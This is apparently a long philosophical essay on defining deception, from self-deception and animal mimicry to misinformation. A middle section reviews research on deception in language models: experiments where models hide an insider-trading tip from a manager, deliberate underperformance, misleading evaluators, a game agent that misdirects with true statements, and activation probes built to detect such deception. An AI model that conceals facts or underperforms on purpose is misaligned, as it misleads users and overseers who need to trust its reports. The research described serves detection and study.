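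Another argument for intention is that wishes often fail to produce beliefs. Most people would like to be richer than they are, but very few come to think that they are. José Luis Bermúdez argues that an account based only on wishes can't explain why people deceive themselves in some cases and not in others, while an intention could explain the difference. Mele can answer that biases vary in strength, partly with what a person stands to lose by being wrong. Someone who wrongly thinks she is rich will soon overdraw her account, but nothing will happen to Beth if she is wrong about her late father. Intentionalists face a similar problem, because they have to explain why people form the intention in some cases and not in others.

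Krstić agrees with the critics that Mele's account leaves out the deception, but agrees with Mele that Beth can deceive herself without intending to. On his view, a wish can set off behaviour whose function is to mislead the person herself, and which persists because it reduces her anxiety or satisfies the wish. She knows that the behaviour makes her feel better, but not how. Krstić offers this only as a sketch. Whether it applies to Beth depends on why she keeps going back to the photographs. If she would stop once they no longer made her feel like the favourite, the habit's function may well be to mislead her. But the photographs might comfort her just as much if she knew that her father had preferred her brothers, and in that case her false belief would be a by-product, as Mele says.

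## Measuring deception in language models

A chatbot that cites a scientific paper that doesn't exist has misled its user, but it isn't obvious that it has deceived her. Researchers who test language models, the systems behind chatbots, have to label many such outputs as deceptive or not. They face the same choices as philosophers and biologists about what counts as deception, but the choices are harder because people disagree about whether language models believe or intend anything.

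### Definitions with and without intention

In 2024 Peter Park and colleagues defined AI deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) explains that this definition is meant for assessing risks and doesn't require the system to have beliefs or goals. The definition groups a poker program's bluffs, a chatbot's habit of agreeing with its users, and a swindler's use of AI to write false messages, because they can do similar harm.

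*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shortens Park and colleagues' definition to outputs that systematically induce or maintain false beliefs, and leaves out the pursuit of another outcome. This affects whether hallucinations, a model's confident fabrications, count as deception. For example, a model may invent a reference because its training rewarded text that looks like a reference. Shi and colleagues count this as deception, but on Park and colleagues' wording it depends on whether producing plausible text is an "outcome" that something is pursuing.

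Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, a survey of the field, take their definition from the study of animal signals. A system's signal is deceptive if:

1. the receiver's action brings, or could bring, some gain to the system;
2. the action is a rational response to what the receiver believes;
3. that belief differs from the system's own.

The third condition is odd in two ways. It relies on what the system believes, although the survey aims to avoid assumptions about mental states. It also allows the receiver's belief to be true. Ibbieta's guards, who correctly believed that Gris was in the cemetery, could count as deceived if Ibbieta stood to benefit from their going there.

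On this definition, an invented reference is normally not deceptive, even if it happens to please a user. It becomes deceptive if the model invents references more often when doing so benefits it more, does this repeatedly in similar situations, and benefits because users believe them. These criteria resemble the biologists' criteria for functional deception, and researchers can test for them without deciding what the model intends. Chen and colleagues distinguish deception from hallucination because the remedies differ. Better training data should reduce hallucination, whereas deception calls for tests in which the model would benefit from misleading people.

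They also object to defining deception only as making false statements, because this misses misleading truths and can't separate deception from hallucination. They add that researchers who require intention sometimes look for it in the reasoning a model writes out before answering, but it is uncertain whether this text reveals any real intention.

Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) keep the intention condition in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*. They propose four risk levels, modelled on the biosafety levels for work on pathogens, for research that builds deceptive systems. They use Ward and colleagues' definition to decide which research needs a level. Their restatement of the definition still requires the deceiver to "intentionally" cause the target's decision or action, and they keep Ward's behavioural test for intention. For an algorithm, they judge intention by its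 design, so an outcome is intended if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure.

They apply the condition loosely, though. Their one-sentence definition of a deceptive algorithm leaves out intention, which appears only in the conditions listed under it. Discussing Cicero, Meta's program for playing the negotiation game Diplomacy, they say that Ward's definition classifies a system by what it causes others to accept, not by what its makers meant to build. Cicero's makers wanted it to be largely honest, but it filtered out messages that would have revealed hostile plans. Someone who takes intention seriously could still call Cicero deceptive, because Ward's condition concerns the other players' *decisions*, which Cicero's makers certainly built it to influence.

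Starace and colleagues make a more serious change to another condition. Ward and colleagues require that the deceiver not believe the false proposition. Starace and colleagues add that the algorithm would behave differently if the proposition were true. This addition excludes the main example that the original definition was built to cover, the weak signaller in Ward's war game, because it defends and would also defend if it were strong. It also excludes a program that tells every buyer "the roof is sound" without checking any roof.

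Shkolnikov's own definition is the narrowest of the five. He uses "deceit" only for an output that misrepresents information the system has, where the system intends both to mislead the recipient and to achieve an objective. The objective may come from someone else.

| Definition | Main purpose | Is it deception when a model with no real source invents one? |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Grouping behaviour that creates similar risks | Depends on what counts as pursuing an outcome |
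| Shi and colleagues | Comparing failures that separate groups of researchers study | Yes, if it is systematic |
| Chen and colleagues | Detecting deception without assuming intentions | No, unless the model has learned to profit from it |
| Starace and colleagues | Deciding which research needs safeguards | No |
| Shkolnikov | Explaining why a model chose an output | No |

### Outputs that only look deceitful

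To show how much an output's real cause can differ from its apparent one, Shkolnikov imagines a system that flips two coins. The first determines whether it will trade on inside information, and the second whether it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the system says that it will trade and won't admit it. Anyone who reads only that statement may call the system deceitful, but it didn't choose concealment because of what the user would believe.

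This is a good objection to judging a system from a single transcript, but a weaker one to Park and colleagues' definition, which requires false beliefs to arise systematically. With fair coins, the system is as likely to admit trading as to deny it, whatever it did, so a user who watched for long enough would learn to ignore it. Coins weighted towards trading and denying would mislead a trusting user much more regularly. Shkolnikov replies that the bias then comes from whoever weighted the coins. If that person did it because the denials were profitable, Krstić could call the arrangement deceptive even though the coins have no intentions.

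Language models have something like the second coin. A model scores every possible next piece of text, and a separate rule then picks one, often with some randomness. The rule can pick an answer that the model scored lower than another. Shkolnikov lists four mistakes that researchers can make in reading such outputs:

- *Deferred commitment* is treating a model's later report of a choice or belief as proof that it had made the choice or held the belief earlier.
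- *Selection misattribution* is treating an output as the model's preference when random selection produced it.
- *Utility misattribution* is treating a preference for a false answer as a preference for misleading someone.
- *Emergence misattribution* is treating a deceptive strategy as the model's own invention when the prompt or the training supplied it.

He tested for each mistake on two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Outsiders can read the scores these models give to possible answers before the models pick one.

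For the first, he showed the models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, so the model was in the same state every time, and no run could contain a secret choice that the others lacked. When he later asked which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten. When the prompt had stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the answer probability. So the models can keep track of a secret, but a later answer doesn't show that there was one. Some lie tests compare a model's answer with what it later says it believed. A mismatch may only mean that the second question prompted a new answer.

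In the second test, the models answered yes-or-no questions about the number of entries in a log of equipment faults. They sometimes returned a false answer even though they had scored the true one higher. This was possible only where the selection rule left the false answer available, as it did in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one in five sampled answers was false. Shkolnikov then let a random selector outside the model choose between "Yes" and "No". It returned the false answer about 53% of the time, although the models preferred the truth in most cases.

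### What the recipient knows

For the third mistake, Shkolnikov rebuilt a well-known experiment by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues, in which GPT-4 played a stock trader, used an inside tip and then hid it from its manager. In Shkolnikov's version, a trader called Alpha has already used the tip, and a manager called Amy asks about it. In some versions Amy knows nothing about where the trade came from, and in others she already knows about the tip. He measured the model's preference for concealment as

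P(concealing answer) / [P(concealing answer) + P(truthful answer)]

Both models favoured concealment more when Amy was uninformed. What she knows should make no difference if a model favours a false answer just because it is inaccurate. The table shows this effect and the results of a later test of the strategy's origin.

| Change in the prompt | Rise in Gemma's preference for concealment (percentage points) | Rise in Qwen's |
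|---|---|---|
| Amy is uninformed, average | 33 | 13 |
| Amy is uninformed, positively worded questions | 59 | 25 |
| Amy is uninformed, negatively worded questions | 8 | 1 |
| The prompt supplies the tactic, direct answer | 48 | 24 |
| The prompt supplies the tactic, answer after written reasoning | 36 | 29 |

Wording had a large effect that the averages don't show. Concealing the tip means answering "No" to a positively worded question, such as "Did non-public information reach you before the announcement?", but "Yes" to a negatively worded one, such as "Was the merger unknown to you until it was announced publicly?" When the question was negatively worded, Amy's knowledge made almost no difference to Qwen.

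The prompt's wording might also explain the effect. When Amy is informed, the prompt states that she knows someone told Alpha about the merger before it was public. This repeats the true answer to the question, so it might make that answer more likely regardless of what the model represents about Amy's beliefs. Shkolnikov ran a follow-up to test whether that representation caused the effect, but the results were inconclusive.

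Telling Alpha to maximise returns also increased concealment. For Gemma, with positively worded questions, the increase was 12 points when concealing the tip preserved Alpha's gains and 3 points when it forfeited them. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. A trader who cared only about returns should have become *more* honest when concealment forfeited gains. The smaller increases in those cases might mean the objective had some influence, but the models often failed questions checking whether they understood the payoffs. Shkolnikov therefore treats this comparison as exploratory.

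The last test varied the prompt to find where the strategy came from. One prompt gave Alpha the objective of preserving its gains and said that it would forfeit them if it named a non-public source. Another added the tactic of attributing the trade to public analysis and not mentioning the source. Adding the tactic greatly increased concealment, as the table shows, which isn't very surprising because the prompt told the model how to conceal the source. Shkolnikov concludes that supplying a motive is not equivalent to supplying a strategy, though he accepts that models may be able to work out such strategies themselves.

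This test is also less relevant to deception than the others. If Pavel's brother had suggested the trick with Pinsk and Minsk, Pavel would still have deceived Trofim by using it. Shkolnikov's definition of deceit likewise allows the objective to come from outside. The origin of a strategy matters more to what he calls agency, which is behaviour driven by an objective of the system's own. He doesn't think any existing experiment has established it.

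All these results come from a preprint by one independent researcher. He preregistered the first three tests and the follow-up, but not the test of where the strategy came from. The general point about selection follows from how language models produce text, so it doesn't depend on his figures. But other researchers would need to repeat the experiment with different wordings and models to confirm the size of the concealment effect.

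### What existing tests cover

Shi and colleagues include the cause of an output in their taxonomy. Suppose a model falsely tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. It may have lacked the facts and produced a plausible sentence, or its training may have rewarded agreeing with users. In either case the deception is *behavioural*, a side effect of training. But if the model has an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, and makes the claim because the user's false belief will serve that objective, the deception is *strategic*. Since the output is the same in every case, they look for the best explanation of it, using evidence such as whether the model misleads more when doing so would serve such an objective. They treat the two labels as ends of a scale because training and a weak objective may both contribute.

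The taxonomy also sorts outputs by what they misrepresent. A model can mislead people about the world, its own confidence, its reasoning, its sources or its abilities. Strategic deception can also be about the model's promises and goals.

A third part of the taxonomy, the mechanism, draws on Chisholm and Feehan and on Carson. It distinguishes fabrication (producing false content), omission (leaving out relevant truths), and "pragmatic distortion" (saying something technically true that misleads through emphasis or implication). Pragmatic distortion includes palters, which are meant to mislead, but also true statements that mislead unintentionally.

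Shi and colleagues used these categories to classify 50 benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers run on models. All 50 test for fabrication, but only nine test for omission. Three cover pragmatic distortion, none as its main subject. Most of the benchmarks (38) test whether models mislead users, while eight test whether they mislead the people evaluating them.

The tests have gaps where the concept of deception is hardest to apply. To score an omission, a tester has to decide what the model should have said, which raises the same problem as Sobel's choice of baseline. To score a misleading truth, the tester has to know what a hearer would infer, such as what John infers from Mary's remark about Valentino's illness. Fabrication is easier to score because the tester can check the statement against the facts. A model could therefore score well on most of these tests while misleading people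 with true statements.

Starace and Soule built a character in a text-based game that works out what a player wants and then gives advice that steers the player elsewhere. In 95.8% of its deceptions, it misdirected the player with true statements and framing rather than fabrication, so checking its statements for falsehoods would have missed nearly all of them. The character was designed to mislead, and the players were other language-model agents, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary chatbots deceive in this way.

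### Detectors trained on one kind of deception

Another approach is to look inside the model. While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on those numbers, here to tell deceptive responses from honest ones. If a probe trained on one kind of deception also detects others, the kinds may have something in common inside the model. Researchers usually report the probe's AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen deceptive response a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

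Some evidence suggests that different kinds of deception share a signal. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on simple factual statements made under instructions to be honest or dishonest. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that this probe scored above 0.96 on concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance, which are quite unlike its training examples. *Rift* (2026) reports that probes trained on lies from one family of models detected lies in other families with an average AUC of 0.933. A probe trained only on English lies scored 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. However, a lie in Russian is the same kind of deception as a lie in English, so these results don't show that a lie detector would detect an omission or a palter.

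Natarajan and colleagues tested different kinds of deception directly, mainly on the model Gemma 2 9B. They took 16 types, including bluffs, white lies, concealment and partial truths, from *In the Mind's Eye*, the National Academies report that found only a family resemblance among types of deception. For each type, they wrote one honest and one deceptive instruction and trained a probe to detect which the model had received. The model's response was the same factual statement under both instructions. They left out the end of each response so that the probe couldn't rely on whether the statement was true. They compared these probes with one that used Goldowsky-Dill's general instructions, on ten sets of deceptive and honest responses.

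| Test | General probe (AUC) | Best of the specific probes (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Lies the model was told to tell in a persuasion game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lies under pressure about facts the model knows | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten tests | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The general probe did worse than guessing on lies told under pressure. Choosing the single probe with the best average on a separate set of examples raised the overall figure only to 0.721. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that deception is "inherently heterogeneous" and recommend matching probes to the kind of deception an organisation fears most.

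The right-hand column overstates how well the specific probes perform, because it gives the best result on each test after trying every one. Luck alone would produce some improvement that way, but it doesn't explain all of it. When the researchers picked the best probe on half of a test's data, it also ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, against 6.25% by chance. They also generated new examples of each type, and the probe for the right type beat the general one in 12 of 16 cases, though it was among the three best in only 8.

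The probe results don't match the philosophers' divisions very closely either. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave very similar scores, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.97. Another, more loosely correlated group included outright lies, concealment and partial truths, which Chisholm and Feehan or Carson would separate. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the 16 types draw on a smaller number of internal signals, and they admit that their probes may partly detect a general intent to deceive.

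A probe can fail on a new kind of deception because it learned a shortcut, even if deception is one concept. Natarajan's general probe flagged harmless fiction and a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained only on neutrally worded examples failed after trivial changes, but that adding four writing styles to the training data let them work on styles absent from that data. Since a change of style alone can make a probe fail, a failure to transfer doesn't by itself show that two kinds of deception are different concepts.

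Even a probe that has learned no shortcuts may fail to transfer between kinds of deception, because the same phenomenon can have several causes. A test for the bacteria that cause pneumonia will miss viral pneumonia, which is still pneumonia. Similarly, a model might use different internal processes to fabricate and to omit, and both could fit one definition of deception. Failure to transfer is a good reason to use more than one detector, but it doesn't settle what "deception" should cover.

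Successful transfer wouldn't prove that deception is one concept, because two kinds of deception may share a feature that isn't what makes them deceptive. That feature might be an instruction to be dishonest, which Natarajan's training method supplies and spontaneous deception lacks. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) addresses this by training probes on each of these two kinds of deception and testing them on the other, and it examines fabrication and omission separately. It found that the signals useful for detecting deception could differ from those that control it, so a probe may detect deceptive responses without identifying what produces them.

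One family of probes in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* detected whether the model was under a deceptive instruction, not whether it had carried out the deception. These probes still flagged deception when the model's answer happened to be correct. They might help someone who wants to know what a model has been told to do, but they can't distinguish successful deception from a failed attempt. No probe of the model alone can fully do so, because whether the user ends up with a false belief depends partly on the user.

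## Whether to keep one concept or use several

Natarajan and colleagues recommend a separate detector for each kind of deception. But they also averaged their results over ten tests, and they needed some general idea of deception to choose those tests. A person can want several concepts for one purpose and a single concept for another, so it helps to consider what each option is good for.

### Five options

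Someone who wants to use "deception" carefully can do at least five things:

1. use one predicate that requires intention, such as the traditional definition or Carson's;
2. use one predicate based on function, so that behaviour is deceptive if its function is to mislead, whether or not anyone intends this;
3. keep a general term, such as "misleading", and name kinds under it, such as lies, palters and mistaken misleading, each with its own conditions;
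4. use several separate concepts with no general term, so that philosophers study lies, biologists study mimicry, and nobody has a word for what the two have in common;
5. record a profile of each case, with an entry for every component and no overall verdict.

Options 3 and 4 are both forms of splitting. A profile goes further, because it describes a case without assigning it to any kind. Options can also be combined, as in *Deception as a Bridging Concept in the Study of Disinformation* (Chadwick and Stanyer, 2021). The paper uses a single predicate, under which deception occurs when an identifiable actor's intention to mislead produces the intended change in people's attitudes or behaviour. It also lists ten variables and 57 indicators for describing how the deception happened.

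### Different questions about the same cases

The table describes seven cases by their components. Its selective reporter is the sincere one from *Algorithms of Deception*, who passes on every 4 but only a fifth of the other numbers.

| Case | Act | Effect on the receiver | Does the sender intend the belief? | Sender's own view of it | What sustains the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steffi and the two Lewises | True but ambiguous statement | False belief | No | Would reject it | Nothing (a single slip) |
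| Steffi mistaken about Friday | False statement | False belief | Yes | Thinks it true | Nothing (a single error) |
| Michael and the bridge | False statement | False belief | Yes | Has no view | The story doesn't say |
| Pavel and Trofim | True statement | False belief | Yes | Knows it is false | His plan, on this occasion |
| The selective reporter | True reports, with others left out | Less accurate estimates | Presumably | Presumably thinks it accurate | His profits, in the story |
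| The firefly, once all predators flash | Copied mating flash | Higher odds for both a mate and a predator | Presumably not | Presumably none | Natural selection, through her meals |
| The babbler's purr after an alarm | Food call without food | Fledglings probably expect food | Presumably not | Unknown | Probably selection, through the fledglings' survival |

Only Pavel satisfies the traditional definition, and the other six fail it for different reasons. The firefly, the babbler, and Steffi in the Lewis case don't intend to cause the belief. The reporter and Steffi in the Friday case think what they convey is true. If Paul learns only that Steffi didn't deceive him, he can't tell whether next time he should ask her which Lewis she means or check her dates. If Audience learns only that the reporter didn't deceive her, she may go back to him next year for figures that will be wrong in the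 same direction.

A predicate based on function gives different answers but has the same defect. The firefly and the babbler now count as deceivers, and so does the reporter if he keeps his method because it misleads people profitably. Steffi doesn't count, and neither does Michael unless he has a habit of bluffing that benefits him, although an English court would treat him much like a liar.

People also ask different questions about these cases. Gertrude, standing in front of the bridge, wants to know whether Michael has any evidence that it is safe. A judge wants to know what he thought when he said it was safe. Someone who may hire him as a guide wants to know what he'll say the next time he doesn't know the answer. A single verdict on whether he deceived Gertrude won't answer all three.

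What a hearer should believe can even depend on the speaker's rule for choosing what to report, which is missing from the table. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* gives the example of a coin that lands on one side twice as often as on the other and is equally likely to favour heads or tails. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports three heads. If he would have reported those three flips however they landed, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, so the odds become 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%. But if his rule is to report every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the odds are 1 to 16, or about 6%.

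A listener who knows the speaker's rule for choosing what to report will get the right answer. One who is wrong about the rule may be 89% sure of a claim when she should be 6% sure, even though every report is true. To predict whether she will be misled, we need to know what she assumes about the rule, which we can't learn from his intentions.

### A puzzle that splitting solved

Splitting a concept can also remove a puzzle. The philosopher Carl Hempel showed that some plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Rudolf Carnap traced the trouble to two meanings of "confirm", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, explains. Evidence E may make a hypothesis H probable, or it may only make H more probable than it was:

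- absolute confirmation: P(H given E) is above some threshold;
- incremental confirmation: P(H given E) > P(H).

Absolute confirmation of a statement carries over to everything the statement implies, but incremental confirmation doesn't always. Suppose that a roof leaks with probability 10% and somebody tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the probability of "the coin landed heads and the roof leaks" rises from 5% to 10%, which confirms that statement incrementally. The statement implies that the roof leaks, but the probability of a leak is still 10%. Someone who treated the two kinds of confirmation as one could wrongly conclude that heads confirms that the roof leaks.

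"Misled" can mean that a person ends up confident of something false, or that they become more confident of it than they were before. In Ward and colleagues' war game, the target is 90% sure that a weak signaller is strong, but it was 90% sure before it saw anything, so it is misled only in the first sense. A rumour that raises someone's confidence in a false accusation from 1% to 10% misleads them only in the second sense. Two people who disagree about whether the target was misled may agree once they specify which sense they mean.

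### Deception as a kind of mimicry

Cases with different entries in the table may still have the same explanation. In *Deception as Mimicry*, Artiga and Paternotte offer one that covers both humans and animals. They treat deception as a kind of mimicry, whereas biologists often treat mimicry as a kind of deception.

Mimicry involves a model and a mimic that resembles it. The harmless dronefly, for example, has the stripes of a honeybee, and predators avoid it. Artiga and Paternotte say a trait mimics a model's trait if its function is to put the receiver in the same representational state as the model's trait would, by being a partial copy of the model. The copy has to be partial because a perfect copy of a bee would be another bee. A representational state is any inner state that is about something and can be accurate or inaccurate, so it doesn't require concepts or sophisticated thought.

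Deception also requires the receiver's state to be false. A predator that sees a dronefly represents a bee when there is no bee. Monarch and viceroy butterflies also resemble each other, but both taste unpleasant, so a bird that has tried one learns to avoid both. Each mimics the other, but on this account neither deceives. The resemblance stops the bird from telling which butterfly it is looking at, but Artiga and Paternotte don't count hiding a truth as deception, so they reject the negative deception that Chisholm and Feehan accepted.

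The definition can cover people because a function may come from natural selection or from somebody's intentions. When Bill Clinton said "I did not have sexual relations with that woman", he copied what an honest speaker would have said if the claim were true. A liar may also use a sentence that nobody has uttered before, and so copy an honest remark that is possible but has never been made. Artiga and Paternotte point out a similar case in animals, a moth caterpillar that looks like a snake but not like any particular species of snake.

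The account can explain Pavel's case, which seems to be a counterexample because his remark is true. His "Pinsk" copies what a liar going to Minsk would have said. Trofim would have seen through that liar and correctly concluded "Minsk". Pavel's remark leads Trofim to the same conclusion, but now it is false. The account also explains why Andrew's operation on Ben's brain isn't deception. The operation doesn't resemble anything that would normally inform Ben about vampires.

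Artiga and Paternotte's earlier definition referred to a "misinformative state", which on Birch's reading could include the effect of an honest but ambiguous signal. Birch and, separately, Fallis and Lewis pointed out that if the phrase means a false belief, nothing can deceive an insect, since insects presumably have no beliefs. Artiga and Paternotte accept both objections and now require the receiver to be in a state with false representational content. An insect can be in such a state without having beliefs. An ambiguous signal leaves its receiver with an incomplete picture of the world, but not a false one.

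This answer depends on what the receiver represents. If an adapted prey firefly represents "mate" when he sees a flash, the predator deceives him. If he represents "mate or predator", his representation is true and she doesn't deceive him. Artiga and Paternotte don't choose a theory of representation, though they point to several that would support the "mate" reading. Their account therefore needs a further argument about what insects represent to settle the dispute over the adapted firefly.

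Artiga and Paternotte also think signalling games suggest the wrong kind of definition. A player in a sender-receiver game has payoffs and a strategy, but the model usually leaves out what the player represents. This is convenient for studying communication between very simple organisms, but a definition of deception based only on what the game contains has to use signals, probabilities and payoffs. Artiga and Paternotte argue that such definitions are unlikely to succeed, because deceiving has to do with making a receiver misrepresent the world. A double bluff like Pavel's uses a true signal, some deceivers may gain nothing, and a stick insect fools its predators without signalling at all. Artiga and Paternotte still value the games for showing how deceptive signals spread and for suggesting what signals mean.

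One consequence, which Artiga and Paternotte accept, is that bacteria can't deceive one another unless they have some minimal form of cognition. They say a case among bacteria might look like deception because it shares typical features with deception, such as a benefit to the sender.

Their account is harder to apply to people than the Clinton example suggests. The seller who says that his leaking roof is sound isn't trying to make the buyer wrong. If the function of his remark is only to make the buyer believe that the roof is sound, then Steffi seems to deceive Paul too, because her remark about Friday has the same sort of function. If the function must include making the belief false, the seller may not be a deceiver, because that isn't his aim. Artiga and Paternotte could reply that the seller imitates an honest speaker, whereas Steffi is one. But she is honest because she believes what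 she says, so the account would then depend on what the speaker believes, as the traditional definition does.

### Generalisation, blame and excuses

A general concept is useful if it supports claims about many different cases. Mimics like the dronefly tend to do best when they are rare. If too many harmless snakes have the venomous coral snake's coloured rings, predators have less reason to avoid the rings. Similarly, the more job references are false, the less employers will rely on them. Someone who treated lies and mimicry as unrelated subjects would have to discover this pattern twice. But part of the pattern also holds for honest mistakes, since people stop relying on a source that is often wrong for any reason. That part supports a term as broad as "misleading", not a narrower one that excludes Steffi.

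A predicate based on function can also connect deceiving others with deceiving oneself, as it does in *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception*.

There may be a moral reason for a general term as well. Fehige and Wessels argue that people want to avoid false beliefs for its own sake, and not only because errors have bad effects. If satisfying people's desires is at least part of their welfare, and we have some duty to increase welfare or avoid harm, then there is often something directly wrong with causing a false belief, apart from any consequences. Steffi leaves Paul's desire unsatisfied just as Pavel leaves Trofim's, even if she deserves no blame.

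Splitting the concept might also weaken a useful accusation. A reader commenting on *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!* compared the human response to lying to an immune system. Accusing someone of lying warns others to fight back, lets the liar know he has been caught, and reminds the accuser to be careful. Few people would be as afraid of being called "a source of inaccurate credences". This is a reason to keep a strong word for accusations, but researchers don't have to use the same word. Another commenter thought that anyone trying to separate intent from effect probably needs new words, because "deceptive" and "lie" are so entangled with social judgement.

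Fine distinctions can also provide excuses, as definitions of lying have long done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a definition by the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius, on which a lie must violate the hearer's right to judge for himself. Grotius concluded that nobody can lie to a child or a madman, or to a sick friend whom a falsehood comforts. Someone with absolute authority over other people's rights could even tell them falsehoods for his own advantage without lying. The twentieth-century philosopher Alan Donagan required that a liar speak freely, so a witness who testifies falsely in fear of his life isn't lying. Critics call such definitions morally lax because they permit acts that would otherwise be open to censure.

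But "it was a palter, not a lie" excuses a speaker only if people consider palters innocent. People who also have the general term "misleading" can answer that he misled his hearer either way. Without a general term, a critic would have to argue separately that each kind of deception is wrong.

A single narrow concept of deception can also provide excuses. Chadwick and Stanyer discuss trials, including those that followed the Watergate and Enron scandals, in which it mattered whether powerful people had deliberately avoided seeing evidence. If deceiving requires knowing or believing that a claim is false, an executive can avoid counting as a deceiver by avoiding evidence against the claim.

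### Carnap's criteria

Carnap called the replacement of a vague concept with a more exact one "explication" and proposed four criteria for judging it, each a matter of degree. The new concept should be similar to the old one in the uses that matter, more exact, fruitful for theory, and as simple as the other three criteria allow. A concept is fruitful if, for example, it helps people state general laws. Fruitfulness can justify departing from ordinary use. The everyday word "fish" once covered whales, and biologists excluded them because doing so was useful for research. In Carnap's view, a concept has no single correct explication, and several can coexist for different purposes.

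Similarity to everyday usage slightly favours a general term with kinds under it. Wehofsits (2023) points out in *The relationship between self-deception and other-deception* that people sometimes use "deception" for false beliefs that a speaker causes unintentionally, such as when a hearer misses the irony in a remark. A predicate that requires intention excludes these cases and most animals. One based on function includes the firefly, but it also counts Krstić's Venetian women as deceivers, which may surprise people. A wide general term can cover all of these cases, and the kinds under it can distinguish them. Birch would give this similarity little weight, since he treats biological deception as a technical term.

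None of the options is exact as it stands. The word "intentionally" doesn't settle whether Carl intended Alison's false belief when he said yes. A predicate based on function requires a theory of functions and, in Artiga and Paternotte's version, a theory of representation too. "Misleading" requires a baseline and a measure of accuracy. A profile does best because doubt about one entry doesn't affect the others. If nobody can tell whether Carl intended Alison's belief, only the entry for intention stays blank, whereas in a predicate with several conditions, one doubtful condition can make the whole verdict doubtful.

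How fruitful a concept of deception is depends on the field. A concept based on intention helps a judge assign blame, and it helps Trofim predict that Pavel will try something else if the first trick fails. A concept based on function helps a biologist explain why predators keep flashing. Separate concepts with no general term could serve both purposes, but they would make it harder to notice what the cases have in common.

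A detailed profile does poorly on simplicity. Even if each of Chadwick and Stanyer's 57 indicators could only be present or absent, there would be about 144 quadrillion possible profiles. Few cases would share one, so it would be hard to learn about one case from another. Chadwick and Stanyer avoid this problem by keeping a yes-or-no definition as well. A general term with a handful of kinds needs a few extra words and does at least reasonably well on the other criteria.

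The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that explication changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Someone who asks whether Steffi deceived Paul may feel that "she misled him by mistake" isn't an answer. Carnap replied that many philosophical problems arise only from the imprecision of ordinary language, and disappear when we state them more exactly. His reply is plausible for the target in the war game, but less so for Paul if he wants to know whether Steffi wronged him, because he can't learn that from a more exact vocabulary.

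Carnap's criteria also apply most naturally to one concept at a time. Brun (2016) notes that Carnap gave no explicit instructions for explicating whole systems of concepts. Someone who divides misleading into kinds is designing a system, and also needs to ask whether the kinds cover all the cases and whether people can tell from the available evidence which kind a case belongs to. Research on false news illustrates some of the problems these questions can raise.

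### Misinformation and disinformation

People use "fake news" for anything from an accidental error to a planned campaign, and politicians use it to attack journalists. Claire Wardle therefore recommends more specific terms under the general heading "information disorder", which she developed with Hossein Derakhshan in a report for the Council of Europe. A summary by the Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe (2019) gives three:

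- *disinformation* is intentionally false content designed to cause harm;
- *misinformation* is false content that someone shares without realising that it is false or misleading;
- *malinformation* is genuine information that someone shares to cause harm.

Wardle and Derakhshan created the term "malinformation", according to *The Age of Information Disorder*. Scholars were already using intention to distinguish misinformation from disinformation. The Social Science Research Council lists several others who have suggested similar definitions, the earliest being Luciano Floridi in 2011. Chadwick and Stanyer say that the distinction became important in their field after 2016, and credit 2017 work by Wardle and Caroline Jack.

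Distinguishing misinformation from disinformation lets a critic say that a newspaper got something wrong without accusing it of propaganda. *Misinformation and Disinformation* defends the distinction as a way to separate sloppy or accidental work from bad-faith efforts to confuse people, while admitting that intent can be hard to determine. The distinction also suggests different remedies, since the facts may be enough to correct a careless editor but not a propagandist.

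The distinction is hard to apply when people pass content on. First Draft's *Information disorder* describes how people who don't realise that a piece of disinformation is false often share it because they believe they are helping others. The Social Science Research Council adds that one story can move back and forth between disinformation and misinformation, depending on who is spreading it and what they think of it. The terms therefore classify acts of sharing better than they classify stories. To sort 10,000 people's shares of a false story by intention, a researcher needs to know what each person believed.

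Chadwick and Stanyer keep the distinction but warn that what looks like misinformation may have begun as an attempt to deceive. They suggest tracing false beliefs back to the interactions that produced them and then following how the beliefs spread. If Ben believes Andrew's lie and repeats it to Gertrude, for example, asking only what Ben intended would miss Andrew's part in it.

Chadwick and Stanyer also separate disinformation from deception by their results. A planted false story that nobody believes is disinformation, but it hasn't deceived anyone. The researchers therefore can't draw all the distinctions they need from intention alone.

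Some of the earlier cases also fit the distinction awkwardly. Michael doesn't know or care whether the bridge is safe. The Social Science Research Council counts indifference to the truth as misinformation, so it would group him with Steffi, whereas English law groups him with the liars. Pavel's remark is true, so it isn't disinformation, and it is malinformation only if he means to harm Trofim as well as mislead him. Pavel, the only person in the table who satisfies the traditional definition of deception, may therefore fall outside all three categories.

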